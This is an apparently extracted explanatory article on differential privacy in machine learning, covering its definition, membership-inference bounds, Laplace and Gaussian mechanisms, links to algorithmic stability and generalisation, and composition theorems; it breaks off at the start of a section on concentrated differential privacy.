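# Differential privacy in machine learning: how it makes learning procedures private, and why it does not measure the privacy of an arbitrary one

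## What does differential privacy promise about a learning procedure?

A procedure that computes something from data about people is differentially private if the probability of each possible result stays nearly the same whether or not any one person's record is in the data. Someone who sees the result can learn about the group, but very little that depends on a particular person having taken part. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) introduced the idea for databases that answer statistical questions, under the name ε-indistinguishability. The U.S. Census Bureau applied a version of it to the 2020 census, and Apple and Google have used it to collect data from iPhones and the Chrome browser.

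A machine learning model also carries information about its training data. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?*, a guide for practitioners, gives the example of a medical model whose parameters should encode that smokers are more likely to have heart disease, but not that Jane Smith has it. Ordinary training does not separate the general pattern from the fact about one person. An outsider may then be able to run a membership inference attack, which uses the model to guess whether a given record was in the training data. If everyone in the data had cancer, correctly guessing that Jane Smith's record was included reveals her diagnosis.

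### Learners and neighbouring datasets

A learning procedure, or learner, is the rule that turns a training dataset into a model. Most learners involve chance. A neural network typically starts from random weights and processes its examples in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models. *Fundamental Limits of Membership Inference Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Aubinais, Gassiat and Piantanida, 2023) therefore treats a learner A as a map from each dataset D to a probability distribution A(D) over model parameters. A trained model is one draw from A(D). For a deterministic learner, such as ordinary least-squares regression, A(D) puts all the probability on a single model.

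Differential privacy is a property of the learning procedure A. Inspecting a trained model cannot show whether A has this property, because a private procedure and a non-private one can produce the same weights. For example, a procedure that ignores its data and always returns the same fixed weights is perfectly private, but a non-private procedure might compute those weights from confidential records.

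The condition compares what a learner does on neighbouring datasets, which differ in one record. Under one common convention, one dataset contains a record that the other lacks. Under the other, the datasets have the same size and one record differs in content. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a guarantee of ε under the add-or-remove convention may be as weak as 2ε under replacement. A reported ε is hard to interpret without knowing the convention.

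The guarantee also depends on whether a record is one training example or everything that one person contributed. The difference can be large, because a procedure with parameter ε for one record has parameter kε for a group of k records. (The slack term δ, introduced below, also gets worse.) Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, discuss a dataset of web links that Facebook prepared for social scientists, in which the protected unit was a single action such as a like or a click. With ε = 0.001 per action, someone who took 1,000 actions has protection similar to ε = 1. Facebook set the parameter so that 99% of users had something close to person-level protection. Kifer and colleagues point out that a data holder can meet a target like this without protecting any real user. If it adds 99 million empty accounts to a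 million real ones, every real user can fall into the unprotected 1%.

### The definition, quantifier by quantifier

A learner A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality has to hold for all neighbouring datasets, including pairs that nobody will ever collect. It also has to hold with D and D′ swapped, so a record can neither raise nor lower a probability by much. A typical patient may hardly change a model while a patient with a rare condition changes it a great deal, and the inequality has to hold for both. Good performance on new examples is no evidence of privacy because, as *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* explains, generalisation is an average over a population, whereas a privacy guarantee has to cover everyone, including outliers.

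The guarantee covers every set S, so nobody has to foresee the harm. S could be the set of models that complete a certain sentence with Jane Smith's address, or the set that would lead an insurer to turn her down. Whatever S is, her record changes the probability that the trained model is in S by a limited amount.

The probabilities are only over the learner's random choices. The datasets are fixed, and the definition contains no assumption about where they came from or what an attacker already knows. A deterministic learner therefore cannot satisfy the definition unless it ignores its data. Suppose the learner produces different models from D and D′, and let S contain only the model from D. The left side is then 1 and the right side is δ, so the inequality fails for every ε and every δ below 1.

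The parameter ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities to at most e^ε. For ε = 0.1, this limit is about 1.105. In *Privacy-Preserving Systems*, a graduate course at Columbia University, Geambasu translates it into a clause for a company's terms and conditions, which says that agreeing to the use of your data will not raise any risk to you by more than 11%. For ε = 1 the limit is 2.7, and for ε = 8 it is almost 3,000.

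The parameter δ is an additive slack, and when it is zero the guarantee is called pure differential privacy. A small δ can still allow a serious leak. Dwork and colleagues consider a procedure that picks one of n records at random and publishes it in full. Changing one record alters the output distribution by only 1/n, so the procedure is (0, 1/n)-differentially private even though every run exposes someone's record. For this reason, they used a definition without δ. A nonzero δ should be far below 1/n, and Geambasu's rule of thumb is 1/n².

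### Randomised response

The simplest procedure that meets the condition, randomised response, is older than the definition. Social scientists use it to ask about illegal or embarrassing behaviour. Each respondent tosses a coin in private. If the coin lands tails, they answer truthfully. If it lands heads, they toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth is.

Someone who has done the thing says "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and someone who has not says "yes" with probability 1/4. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3, as do the probabilities of "no", so the procedure is differentially private with ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and δ = 0. A "yes" does not prove that someone has done the thing, since a quarter of the people who have not also say "yes".

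The survey can still be used to estimate the share p of the population that has done the thing. The expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2, so if 400 of 1,000 respondents say "yes", p is about 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 30%. This estimate is less precise than one from a survey with honest answers, with a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points instead of 1.4.

Changing the coin's bias changes ε. *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Balle, Barthe and Gaboardi, 2018) gives the general rule that telling the truth with probability (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1) satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy. With δ = 0, a respondent tells the truth 52.5% of the time at ε = 0.1, barely better than a coin toss, and lies about once in 3,000 answers at ε = 8.

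### What an attacker can gain

These truth-telling rates are also the limits on membership inference. Suppose an attacker knows every record in the training data except Jane Smith's, and wants to decide from the trained model whether her record was there too. Any attack comes down to choosing a set S of models for which the attacker will say "member". If D contains her record and D′ does not, then Pr[A(D) ∈ S] is the attack's true positive rate and Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] is its false positive rate. The definition becomes

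true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

The definition also limits correct "non-member" guesses. Applying it to the models outside S, with D and D′ swapped, shows that the true negative rate is at most e^ε times the false negative rate, plus δ. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) state both limits in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*. They note that, for δ = 0, a procedure is differentially private exactly when both limits hold for every test and every neighbouring pair.

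Now let membership be a fair coin toss and let a be the attacker's chance of guessing right, which is the average of the true positive and true negative rates. Adding the two inequalities with δ = 0 and halving gives a ≤ e^ε(1 − a), so

a ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

Randomised response reaches this value exactly, so no better bound follows from ε alone. The table also shows the highest true positive rate that a more cautious attacker can achieve when wrongly labelling only 5% of non-members as members.

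| ε | Best balanced guess | Highest true positive rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 5.5% |
| 0.5 | 62.2% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 13.6% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

The protection is strong below ε = 1 and weakens quickly above it; Kifer and colleagues describe the limit on the cautious attacker as almost vacuous by ε = 3. With δ = 0, seeing the model can multiply the odds that an attacker assigns to Jane Smith's membership by at most e^ε. If the attacker starts with a probability of 1%, it can rise to at most 2.7% at ε = 1 and 96.8% at ε = 8.

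These figures are upper limits that hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows all the other records, and even for the most exposed record in the least favourable dataset. A learner with ε = 8 may leak far less than 99.97% suggests, but its ε does not rule out that much leakage. *The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) calls the choice of an acceptable limit "a social question".

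### What stays learnable

All of these limits concern the effect of one record, but much of what a model reveals about a person does not depend on that person's record. In Dwork's example, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurer of a smoker named Mary learns of the finding and raises her premiums. The finding harms Mary, but it would have harmed her just as much if she had stayed out of the study. Differential privacy limits only the harm that comes from her taking part. A stricter standard that required results to teach nothing about anyone would also forbid the finding, which would remove most of the reason for collecting medical data.

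Kifer and colleagues add cases that feel more like a breach of privacy. Facebook "likes" correlate with sexual orientation, religion and political views. A differentially private learner can learn these correlations, and anyone can then apply them to a user whose likes are public. Secrets that appear in many records are also exposed. Relatives' genomes contain much of a person's own genome, and removing one friend's posts does not remove a rumour that the whole circle of friends has posted. The group rule above gives some protection when only a few people hold the secret, but almost none when hundreds do.

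### Noise scaled to sensitivity

To meet the condition, a designer has to add enough randomness to mask the largest change that one record can cause. Dwork and colleagues defined this largest change as the sensitivity of a function f, which is the most that f(D) and f(D′) can differ over all neighbouring datasets D and D′. Sensitivity depends only on the function, not on the data at hand.

A count has sensitivity 1. The average age of N people, with ages limited to the range 0 to 120, has sensitivity 120/N when one person replaces another. The sensitivity of a histogram depends on the convention for neighbours. It is 1 if neighbours differ by adding a person, which changes one bar by 1, and 2 if they differ by replacing a person, which can lower one bar by 1 and raise another by 1. Neither value depends on the number of bars, so a histogram with a thousand bars needs no more noise per bar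 than one with ten.

The Laplace mechanism releases f(D) plus a random number from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric peak whose density at y is proportional to e^(−|y|/b). The designer sets the scale b to the sensitivity divided by ε. Moving the peak by a distance d changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^(d/b). Changing one record moves the peak by at most the sensitivity, so the factor is at most e^ε, as pure differential privacy requires. For a count at ε = 0.1, the scale is 10, and the released figure is off by 10 on average. An error of that size makes a count of the brown-eyed people in a room useless but makes no practical difference to a count in the millions. Because the noise does not grow with the dataset, privacy reduces accuracy less when there are more data.

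The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise instead of Laplace noise and measures sensitivity by Euclidean distance. This suits learners, whose output is a long list of numbers. If one record can move each of 10,000 parameters by 1, Laplace noise is scaled to the sum of the changes, which is 10,000, while Gaussian noise is scaled to the Euclidean distance, which is only 100. Balle and colleagues give the classical rule that, for a Euclidean sensitivity Δ and ε below 1, a variance of at least 2Δ² ln(1.25/δ)/ε² is enough for (ε, δ)-differential privacy. For Δ = 1, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, this gives a standard deviation of about 9.7.

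Gaussian noise never gives pure differential privacy, however much the designer adds. The ratio between two normal densities with different means grows without limit towards the tails, so for any fixed ε, some outputs violate the bound. Those outputs are very rare, and δ accounts for them.

### Post-processing

Once a learner is private, everything that anyone does with the resulting model is private too, as long as they do not return to the training data. The proof takes one step. Let g be any function of the model, such as its prediction for a certain patient. The event that g(A(D)) falls in some set is the same as the event that A(D) falls in the set of models that g sends there. The definition covers every set of models, so it covers this one, with the same ε and δ. (If g is itself random, the argument applies to each of its possible random choices and carries over to the average.)

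Once a model has been trained with differential privacy, its owner can publish the weights, answer any number of queries, compress the model or fine-tune it on unrelated data without changing the bounds on membership inference. The bounds also hold against attacks invented later, because any such attack is a function of the model. The protection does not cover further use of the original records, for instance to train a second model.

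### The privacy profile

A procedure that satisfies the condition for one pair (ε, δ) also satisfies it for larger values of either, and usually for other pairs with a smaller ε and a larger δ, so a single pair does not fully describe its guarantee. Balle and colleagues define the privacy profile as the curve that gives, for each ε, the smallest δ for which the condition holds. In symbols, δ(ε) is the largest value of Pr[A(D) ∈ S] − e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] over all neighbouring datasets and all sets S.

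For the basic mechanisms the curve has an exact formula. With Laplace noise of scale b on a single number of sensitivity Δ, δ equals 1 − e^((ε − Δ/b)/2) until ε reaches Δ/b, and is zero from there on. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and writing θ for Δ/σ and Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution,

δ(ε) = Φ(θ/2 − ε/θ) − e^ε · Φ(−θ/2 − ε/θ).

This curve falls quickly but never reaches zero. When σ equals Δ, δ is about 0.13 at ε = 1, 0.02 at ε = 2, 0.0015 at ε = 3 and 0.00005 at ε = 4. All four pairs describe the same mechanism, so someone who reports only one can make it look more or less private by choosing which.

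The 2020 census shows how much of a privacy guarantee a single (ε, δ) pair can leave out. The Census Bureau published ε = 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for its redistricting data. That pair alone does not rule out an attacker who finds nearly every member at a false positive rate of 1%. Terada and colleagues analyzed the fuller guarantee from which the Bureau had derived the pair. They found that, at the same false positive rate, it restricts the attacker as much as pure differential privacy with ε = 4.25 would, which caps the true positive rate at about 70%.

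Balle and colleagues also observe that every mechanism has a privacy profile, even a learner that nobody designed to be private. This leaves open whether the profile measures that learner's privacy, because the definition of differential privacy was written as a condition for a designer to meet. Aubinais and colleagues regard differential privacy as a tool for inducing privacy, not for measuring the privacy a learner already has.

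## In what sense is differential privacy a form of stability?

Learning theorists were studying how much one record can change a learner's result long before anyone defined differential privacy. They wanted to know when a model's error on its training data is a good estimate of its error on new data. The training error is usually too low, because the learner chose the model to fit those records. But if a learner has algorithmic stability, meaning that replacing any one record would hardly change its model's performance, the model cannot fit its training records much better than new ones.

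Like stability, differential privacy limits the effect of one record, but it is a stronger condition than the usual forms of stability. A private learner is therefore stable, and its training error is a fair guide to its error on new data. A stable learner need not be private, and some very stable learners reveal entire records.

### Stability of the loss

A loss ℓ(w, z) is a number that measures how badly a model w does on a record z. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, introduced uniform stability, which limits how much the loss can change. In the version with replaced records, a deterministic learner A is uniformly γ-stable if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every record z,

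|ℓ(A(D), z) − ℓ(A(D′), z)| ≤ γ.

For a learner that uses randomness, a common version of stability compares expected losses before and after replacing one record. Bousquet and Elisseeff's definition removes a record instead, and a learner that is β-stable under their definition is 2β-stable under this one.

Like differential privacy, uniform stability is a worst-case condition, covering every dataset and every test record. Weaker kinds of stability take an average. The nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training record, is stable on average but not uniformly. Bousquet and Elisseeff cite a bound on the average change in its error when one record is removed, which is 0.000016 for 100,000 records. But replacing the nearest record can turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so the classifier has no useful uniform stability. It also has no privacy,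 because the trained model is a copy of the training data.

### Stability of the output distribution

Differential privacy limits the change in the probability of every set of models, while uniform stability limits only the change in the loss. In *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015) therefore treat differential privacy as a kind of stability. They call it max-KL stability, after a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, and note that older definitions of stability concerned the error of a learner's output, while differential privacy concerns the output's distribution.

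Suppose someone modifies a learner to store its training data in extra parameters that never affect a prediction. The loss on every record is the same as before, so the learner is as stable as it was. But it is not differentially private, because the set S in the definition can be the set of models whose extra parameters contain Jane Smith's record.

### Why a private learner generalises

Let A be (ε, δ)-differentially private when one record replaces another, and let the loss lie between 0 and 1. Fix a record z and a number t, and let S be the set of models whose loss on z exceeds t. The definition gives

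Pr[ℓ(A(D), z) > t] ≤ e^ε · Pr[ℓ(A(D′), z) > t] + δ.

Averaging both sides over all t from 0 to 1 turns each probability into an expected loss, so the expected loss under D is at most e^ε times the expected loss under D′, plus δ. Since no expected loss exceeds 1, the two differ by at most e^ε − 1 + δ. *Learning with Differential Privacy* (Wang, Lei and Fienberg, 2016) proves this bound, so every private learner is uniformly stable.

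To get from stability to generalisation, we must also assume that the n training records are independent draws from one population, which differential privacy does not require. Let z′ be one more record drawn from the same population, and let Dᵢ be the dataset D with its i-th record zᵢ replaced by z′.

- The expected loss of A(D) on z′ is the expected loss on new data.
- The expected loss of A(Dᵢ) on z′ is the expected loss on a record used in training. Because zᵢ and z′ are interchangeable draws, it equals the expected loss of A(D) on zᵢ.

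D and Dᵢ are neighbouring datasets, so these two expected losses differ by at most e^ε − 1 + δ. Averaging over i gives the same bound on the expected gap between the loss on new data and the loss on the training data. For a uniformly γ-stable learner, the same swap of records bounds this gap by γ.

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 the bound is 0.105, but for ε = 1 it is 1.72, which is useless for a loss that cannot exceed 1. The limit on balanced guesses from the previous section gives a sharper bound. With δ = 0, no event's probability can change by more than (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), so neither can the expected loss. This limit is 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.9993 at ε = 8. A learner with a large ε may still generalise well, but for reasons other than its ε.

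These bounds hold on average over training datasets, and a particular dataset could do worse. For uniformly stable learners, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, proved that, with probability at least 1 − p, the gap is at most a constant times

γ ln(1/p) + M√(ln(1/p)/n),

where the loss lies between 0 and M. In Bousquet and Elisseeff's original bound, the stability term was larger by a factor of about √n. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen also showed that no better bound of this kind follows from uniform stability alone.

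For private learners, a generalization bound that holds with high probability is harder to obtain when δ is above zero. Liu, Fan and Gündüz (2026), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds*, derived a bound in which the probability of a large generalization gap includes a term proportional to n√(δ/ε), so it is informative only if δ is far below ε/n². With 100,000 records and ε = 0.1, δ must be far below 10⁻¹¹, which is stricter than the rule of thumb of 1/n².

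Private answers also stay reliable when an analyst picks each question after seeing earlier answers, as happens when researchers reuse a dataset. If the analyst receives exact sample averages, a number of questions proportional to the sample size is enough to find one whose sample average is far from the population average. Bassily, Nissim and colleagues proved that private answers that are accurate for the sample are also accurate for the population, up to a constant factor, even when the questions depend on earlier answers. The dataset size needed to answer k questions then grows with √k instead of k.

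### Stable learners that are not private

Many standard methods, including logistic regression and support vector machines, choose the weights w that minimise the average loss on the training data plus a penalty on large weights:

J(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(w, zᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

This is regularised empirical risk minimisation. Assume the loss is convex in w and L-Lipschitz, which means moving w by a distance d changes the loss by at most Ld. For logistic regression and support vector machines, L = 1 if no record's feature vector is longer than 1.

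Let w minimise J for D, and let w′ minimise the corresponding objective J′ for D′. The penalty makes both objectives curve upwards at least as fast as (λ/2)‖w‖², so moving from one minimum to the other raises the objective by at least (λ/2)‖w − w′‖²:

J(w′) − J(w) ≥ (λ/2)‖w − w′‖² and J′(w) − J′(w′) ≥ (λ/2)‖w − w′‖².

Now add the two inequalities. The objectives J and J′ differ only in the loss on one record, so everything else on the left cancels. What remains is the change in two losses between w and w′, divided by n, which is at most 2L‖w − w′‖/n. Hence λ‖w − w′‖² ≤ 2L‖w − w′‖/n, and

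‖w − w′‖ ≤ 2L/(λn).

Bousquet and Elisseeff prove an equivalent bound for removed records. For L = 1, λ = 0.01 and n = 100,000, replacing a record moves the weights by at most 0.002. The loss on any record then also changes by at most 0.002, so the learner is uniformly stable with γ = 0.002 and its expected generalisation gap is at most 0.002.

This learner is deterministic, so it cannot be differentially private. An attacker who knows all the other records can train one model with Jane Smith's record and one without it, and check which has exactly the published weights. A difference of 0.002 is tiny for someone who uses the predictions but easy to see in the weights. (Noise scaled to this distance would hide it.)

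The weights can even reveal a record that the attacker does not have. At the minimum, the gradient of J is zero, so

λw + (1/n) Σ ∇ℓ(w, zᵢ) = 0.

An attacker who knows λ and every record except Jane's can compute every term but hers and solve for it. In logistic regression, the gradient for one record is a multiple of that person's feature vector, so Jane's gradient gives the ratios between all her features. Most such models include an intercept, a feature with the same known value for everyone, which lets the attacker recover the features themselves from the ratios. The sign of the intercept's entry in her gradient gives her label, which might be a diagnosis. This works when training has run to convergence and the published weights have enough digits.

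Some stable learners output training records directly. Bousquet and Elisseeff show that a standard form of the support vector machine is uniformly stable. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Private Empirical Risk Minimization, Revisited*, point out that people often write its solution using exact data points. With a nonlinear kernel, which lets the method draw curved boundaries, the best classifier is a weighted sum of functions centred on training records. Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2009), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, call this form "inherently non-private".

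A randomised learner can be stable without keeping its training records private. Suppose a learner picks √n of its n records at random and trains on them without adding noise. Wang and colleagues show that this learner is (0, 1/√n)-differentially private. With 100,000 records, it trains on 316 and δ is 0.0032, so its expected generalisation gap is at most 0.0032. But it could still publish all 316 records in full every time it runs, so a δ of this size is too large to protect privacy.

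### Which problems a private learner can solve

Stability also helps determine which problems can be learned. In the setting that Wang and colleagues study, a problem is learnable if some learner's expected loss on new data approaches the best possible value as n grows, at a rate that holds for every population. Without a privacy requirement, a learner that nearly minimises the training loss may overfit and so fail to learn. Earlier work showed that a problem is learnable exactly when some stable learner nearly minimises the training loss.

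Because a private learner is already stable, Wang and colleagues can prove that a problem is learnable with pure differential privacy exactly when some private learner approaches the minimum training loss as the number of records n grows. Its ε must also shrink towards zero, which is easy to arrange by running the learner on a random subset of √n records. For a learner with ε = 1 and 100,000 records, their bound on the ε of the subset version is about 0.015.

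Subsampling also explains why every privately learnable problem has a private learner with nearly minimal training loss. If we treat the dataset itself as the population, a random subset of it is a sample from that population. A learner that works for every population can therefore be run on the subset, and the model it outputs must do nearly as well on the whole dataset as the best available model.

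Some easy problems are not privately learnable. Suppose each record is a number between 0 and 1, with label 1 if it lies above an unknown threshold and 0 otherwise. Without privacy, any cut between the highest 0 and the lowest 1 will do. Wang and colleagues rework an argument by Chaudhuri and Hsu that no learner with pure differential privacy can solve this problem:

1. Construct about e^(εn) datasets of n records, each with its points crowded around a different threshold, half on either side.
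2. To fit one of these datasets well, the learner must put most of its probability, say 90%, on the tiny interval around that dataset's threshold.
3. Replacing all n records turns any of the datasets into any other. By the group rule from the previous section, this changes a probability by a factor of at most e^(εn).
4. A learner trained on the first dataset must therefore still give each of the other intervals a probability of at least 0.9 · e^(−εn). Together they receive about 90%, so the correct interval cannot have 90% too.

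More data do not help, because the number of datasets in the construction grows with n. Allowing a small δ does not help either. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Indistinguishability of Learning Algorithms*, report the later result that a class of yes-or-no classifiers is learnable with (ε, δ)-differential privacy exactly when its Littlestone dimension is finite. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes that an opponent can force on the best learner that predicts labels one at a time. It is infinite for thresholds, since the opponent can always ask about a point inside the still-undecided interval and declare the learner's answer wrong.

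### Learners that use little information

Another way to describe stability is to measure how much a trained model reveals about the dataset as a whole. Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, do this with mutual information, which is the average number of bits that the model and the dataset have in common. They call differential privacy "a distributional stability condition" and compare it with a limit on these bits. If a classifier's learner reveals at most d bits about n training records, the probability that its error rate on new data differs from its training error rate by more than η is less than

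(d + 1)/(2nη² − 1).

For d = 2, n = 100,000 and η = 0.05, this is 0.6%.

By the same group rule, pure differential privacy limits the mutual information between the model and a dataset of n records to εn/ln 2 bits. This argument fails when δ is above zero, because a leak that happens with probability δ can be of any size.

A learner can also use very little information without being private. Consider functions that equal 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else, and a learner that picks at random among the functions that agree with all its training examples. Bassily, Moran and colleagues show that the mutual information between this learner's output and its training data is at most 2 bits, however many possible points there are. Yet if any training example has the label 1, the learner's output reveals that example's location. This disclosure adds little to the mutual information because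 mutual information averages over datasets from one population, where the point labelled 1 is always the same. Differential privacy also compares datasets in which that point differs. A purely differentially private learner that outputs functions of this kind needs more examples as the number of possible points grows.

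## What happens to the guarantee when the same data are used many times?

Data about people are usually used more than once. A hospital may train several models on the same records, and training a neural network can take thousands of steps, each using the data again. Small disclosures can then add up to a large one. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (Steinke, 2022) gives the example of an employer that can see how many of its staff are receiving cancer treatment. A single count identifies nobody, but if the count rises on the day a new employee joins, the employer learns that she is being treated for cancer.

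Noise hides her only for a limited number of answers. A count released with ε = 0.1 is off by 10 on average. If the employer receives the same count 100 times, with fresh noise each time, it can average the answers to reduce the standard error to 1.4.

Older privacy methods have no rule for how privacy loss accumulates when the same data are used many times. One of them, k-anonymity, blurs records until each matches at least k − 1 others. *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* explains that attackers can defeat such methods by combining a release with other information. Researchers identified some of the people in a Netflix dataset of film ratings by matching it with public ratings on IMDb. Differential privacy does have rules for repeated use, called composition theorems, which give a guarantee for several private results taken together.

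### The values add up

Basic composition is the simplest of these theorems. If one procedure is (ε₁, δ₁)-differentially private and another is (ε₂, δ₂)-differentially private, publishing both results is (ε₁ + ε₂, δ₁ + δ₂)-differentially private. So k runs that are each (ε, δ)-differentially private are together (kε, kδ)-differentially private.

The probability of a pair of results from two independent runs is the product of their separate probabilities. If δ = 0 for both runs, changing one record multiplies those probabilities by at most e^ε₁ and e^ε₂, so it multiplies the product by at most e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

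The general proof also covers a second procedure that uses the first one's result. Let S be a set of pairs of results. Let q(y) be the probability that, after a first result y, the second procedure run on D gives a result z such that (y, z) is in S. Let q′(y) be the same probability for D′.

1. The definition gives q(y) ≤ e^ε₂ · q′(y) + δ₂. Since q(y) is also at most 1, it is at most h(y) + δ₂, where h(y) is the smaller of 1 and e^ε₂ · q′(y).
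2. The probability of a pair in S under D is the average of q(y) over the first procedure's results on D. It is therefore at most the average of h(y), plus δ₂.
3. Because h lies between 0 and 1, it behaves like the bounded losses in the previous section. Its average under D is at most e^ε₁ times its average under D′, plus δ₁.
4. Under D′, the average of h is at most e^ε₂ times the average of q′, which is the probability of a pair in S under D′.

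Putting these together gives the factor e^(ε₁ + ε₂) and the slack δ₁ + δ₂.

The total ε can be exactly the sum of the individual ε values. Suppose a designer releases 100 counts, each with Laplace noise for ε = 0.1, and Jane Smith's record raises every count by 1. If every noisy count is at or above the true count with her record included, the results are exactly e^10 times as likely with her record as without it. Pure differential privacy therefore cannot guarantee a total ε below 10. But Steinke points out that such results are extremely rare, with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰, because all 100 noise values have to be positive. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) notes that no total smaller than the sum holds for all mechanisms without some extra δ. A tiny extra δ is enough to make the total much smaller.

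### Why the losses partly cancel

The improvement comes from looking at the privacy loss of each result y:

L(y) = ln( Pr[A(D) = y] / Pr[A(D′) = y] ).

A positive loss is evidence for D over D′, and a negative loss is the reverse. Pure differential privacy keeps the loss between −ε and ε. For independent runs the probabilities multiply, so the total loss is the sum of the losses from each run.

Suppose the true dataset is D and we use randomised response with ε = 0.1. The respondent tells the truth 52.5% of the time, giving a loss of +0.1, and lies 47.5% of the time, giving a loss of −0.1. The average loss is only 0.005. Over 100 runs the total averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. It reaches 10 only if all 100 answers are true, which has a probability of about 10⁻²⁸.

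Something similar happens with every private mechanism. The loss cannot equal ε for every result, because all the probabilities under D would then be e^ε times those under D′, and both sets have to sum to 1. In 2010, Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan, in *Boosting and Differential Privacy*, proved that the average loss is at most ε(e^ε − 1), which is close to ε² when ε is small. They then bounded the chance that the total strays far above its average. The result is advanced composition: k runs of (ε, δ)-differentially private mechanisms are together (ε′, kδ + δ′)-differentially private, with

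ε′ = ε√(2k ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

The designer chooses δ′. For 100 steps with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, choosing δ′ = 10⁻⁵ gives a total ε of 4.80 + 1.05 = 5.85, compared with 10 for the simple sum. Steinke proves a sharper bound of ε²/2 on the average loss per step, which lowers the total to 5.30.

The part that allows for bad luck grows with √k, and the part for the average loss grows with k. With few runs, the allowance for luck makes the total from Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan's formula larger than the simple sum. For ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁵, the formula gives the smaller total only from 29 runs onwards.

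Advanced composition lets a designer add less noise. Suppose 100 counts must together satisfy ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Under the simple sum, each count gets ε = 0.01 and is off by 100 on average. Under Steinke's version of advanced composition, each count is off by 49 on average.

### The best possible bound

Kairouz and colleagues found the smallest total that holds for every sequence of k mechanisms with the same ε and δ. Their proof shows that randomised response is the worst case. For any private mechanism and any two neighbouring datasets D and D′, someone could reproduce the mechanism's results by post-processing a single randomised response to the question "is the dataset D or D′?". Post-processing cannot weaken a guarantee, so k mechanisms leak at most as much as k randomised responses. Randomised response is also one of the mechanisms the theorem covers, so no smaller total would be correct.

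The calculation then only involves counting true answers. Let δ = 0 for each step, and let p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε) be the probability of a true answer. If ℓ of the k answers are true, the total loss is (2ℓ − k)ε. The smallest δ for a total of ε′ is

δ(ε′) = Σ C(k, ℓ) · p^ℓ · (1 − p)^(k−ℓ) · max(0, 1 − e^(ε′ − (2ℓ − k)ε)),

where the sum runs over ℓ from 0 to k and C(k, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ of the k answers. For 100 steps with ε = 0.1, the total is about 4.31 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

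If the steps have different values of ε, it also matters which answers are true, so the formula has a term for every subset of the steps, or about 10¹⁵ terms for 50 steps. Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, proved that computing this total exactly is #P-complete, even when every δ is zero and the values of ε are small. An efficient algorithm for it could also count the solutions of every problem in the class NP, so almost nobody expects one to exist.

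This matters little in practice, because Murtagh and Vadhan also give an efficient algorithm that approximates the optimal total as closely as the user wants. They built it into a tool that helps researchers divide a total ε among the statistics they want to publish. In their comparison, the optimal total was 30–40% lower than the total from the 2010 formula.

### What privacy accountants track

A privacy accountant computes an upper bound on the total ε of a sequence of steps. The optimal composition theorem gives the tightest bound possible when only an (ε, δ) pair is known for each step. A designer usually knows the whole mechanism and can use that knowledge to get a much tighter bound.

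Suppose each of 100 steps adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of ten times the sensitivity Δ. Each step alone is (0.46, 5 × 10⁻⁸)-differentially private. At δ = 10⁻⁵, composing these pairs gives a total ε of 46 by the simple sum, or about 33 by Steinke's formula. The true ε at that δ is about 4.4.

To get the true figure, we can treat the 100 results as a single list of 100 numbers. If a record can move each number by Δ, it can move the list by a Euclidean distance of √100 · Δ = 10Δ, which equals the standard deviation of the noise. The 100 steps therefore have exactly the same privacy profile as one release with σ = Δ. In general, if μ is the ratio Δ/σ for a step (written θ in the first section), the steps combine as

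μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μₖ²).

One hundred steps with μ = 0.1 give μ = 1.

Gaussian differential privacy extends this rule to other mechanisms. A mechanism is μ-Gaussian differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets D and D′, telling D from D′ by its output is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a normal distribution with mean 0 or mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. The values of μ combine by the same formula.

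Concentrated differential privacy limits the privacy loss L through its exponential moments. A mechanism has parameter ρ if, for every t ≥ 0,

E[e^(tL)] ≤ e^(t(t + 1)ρ).

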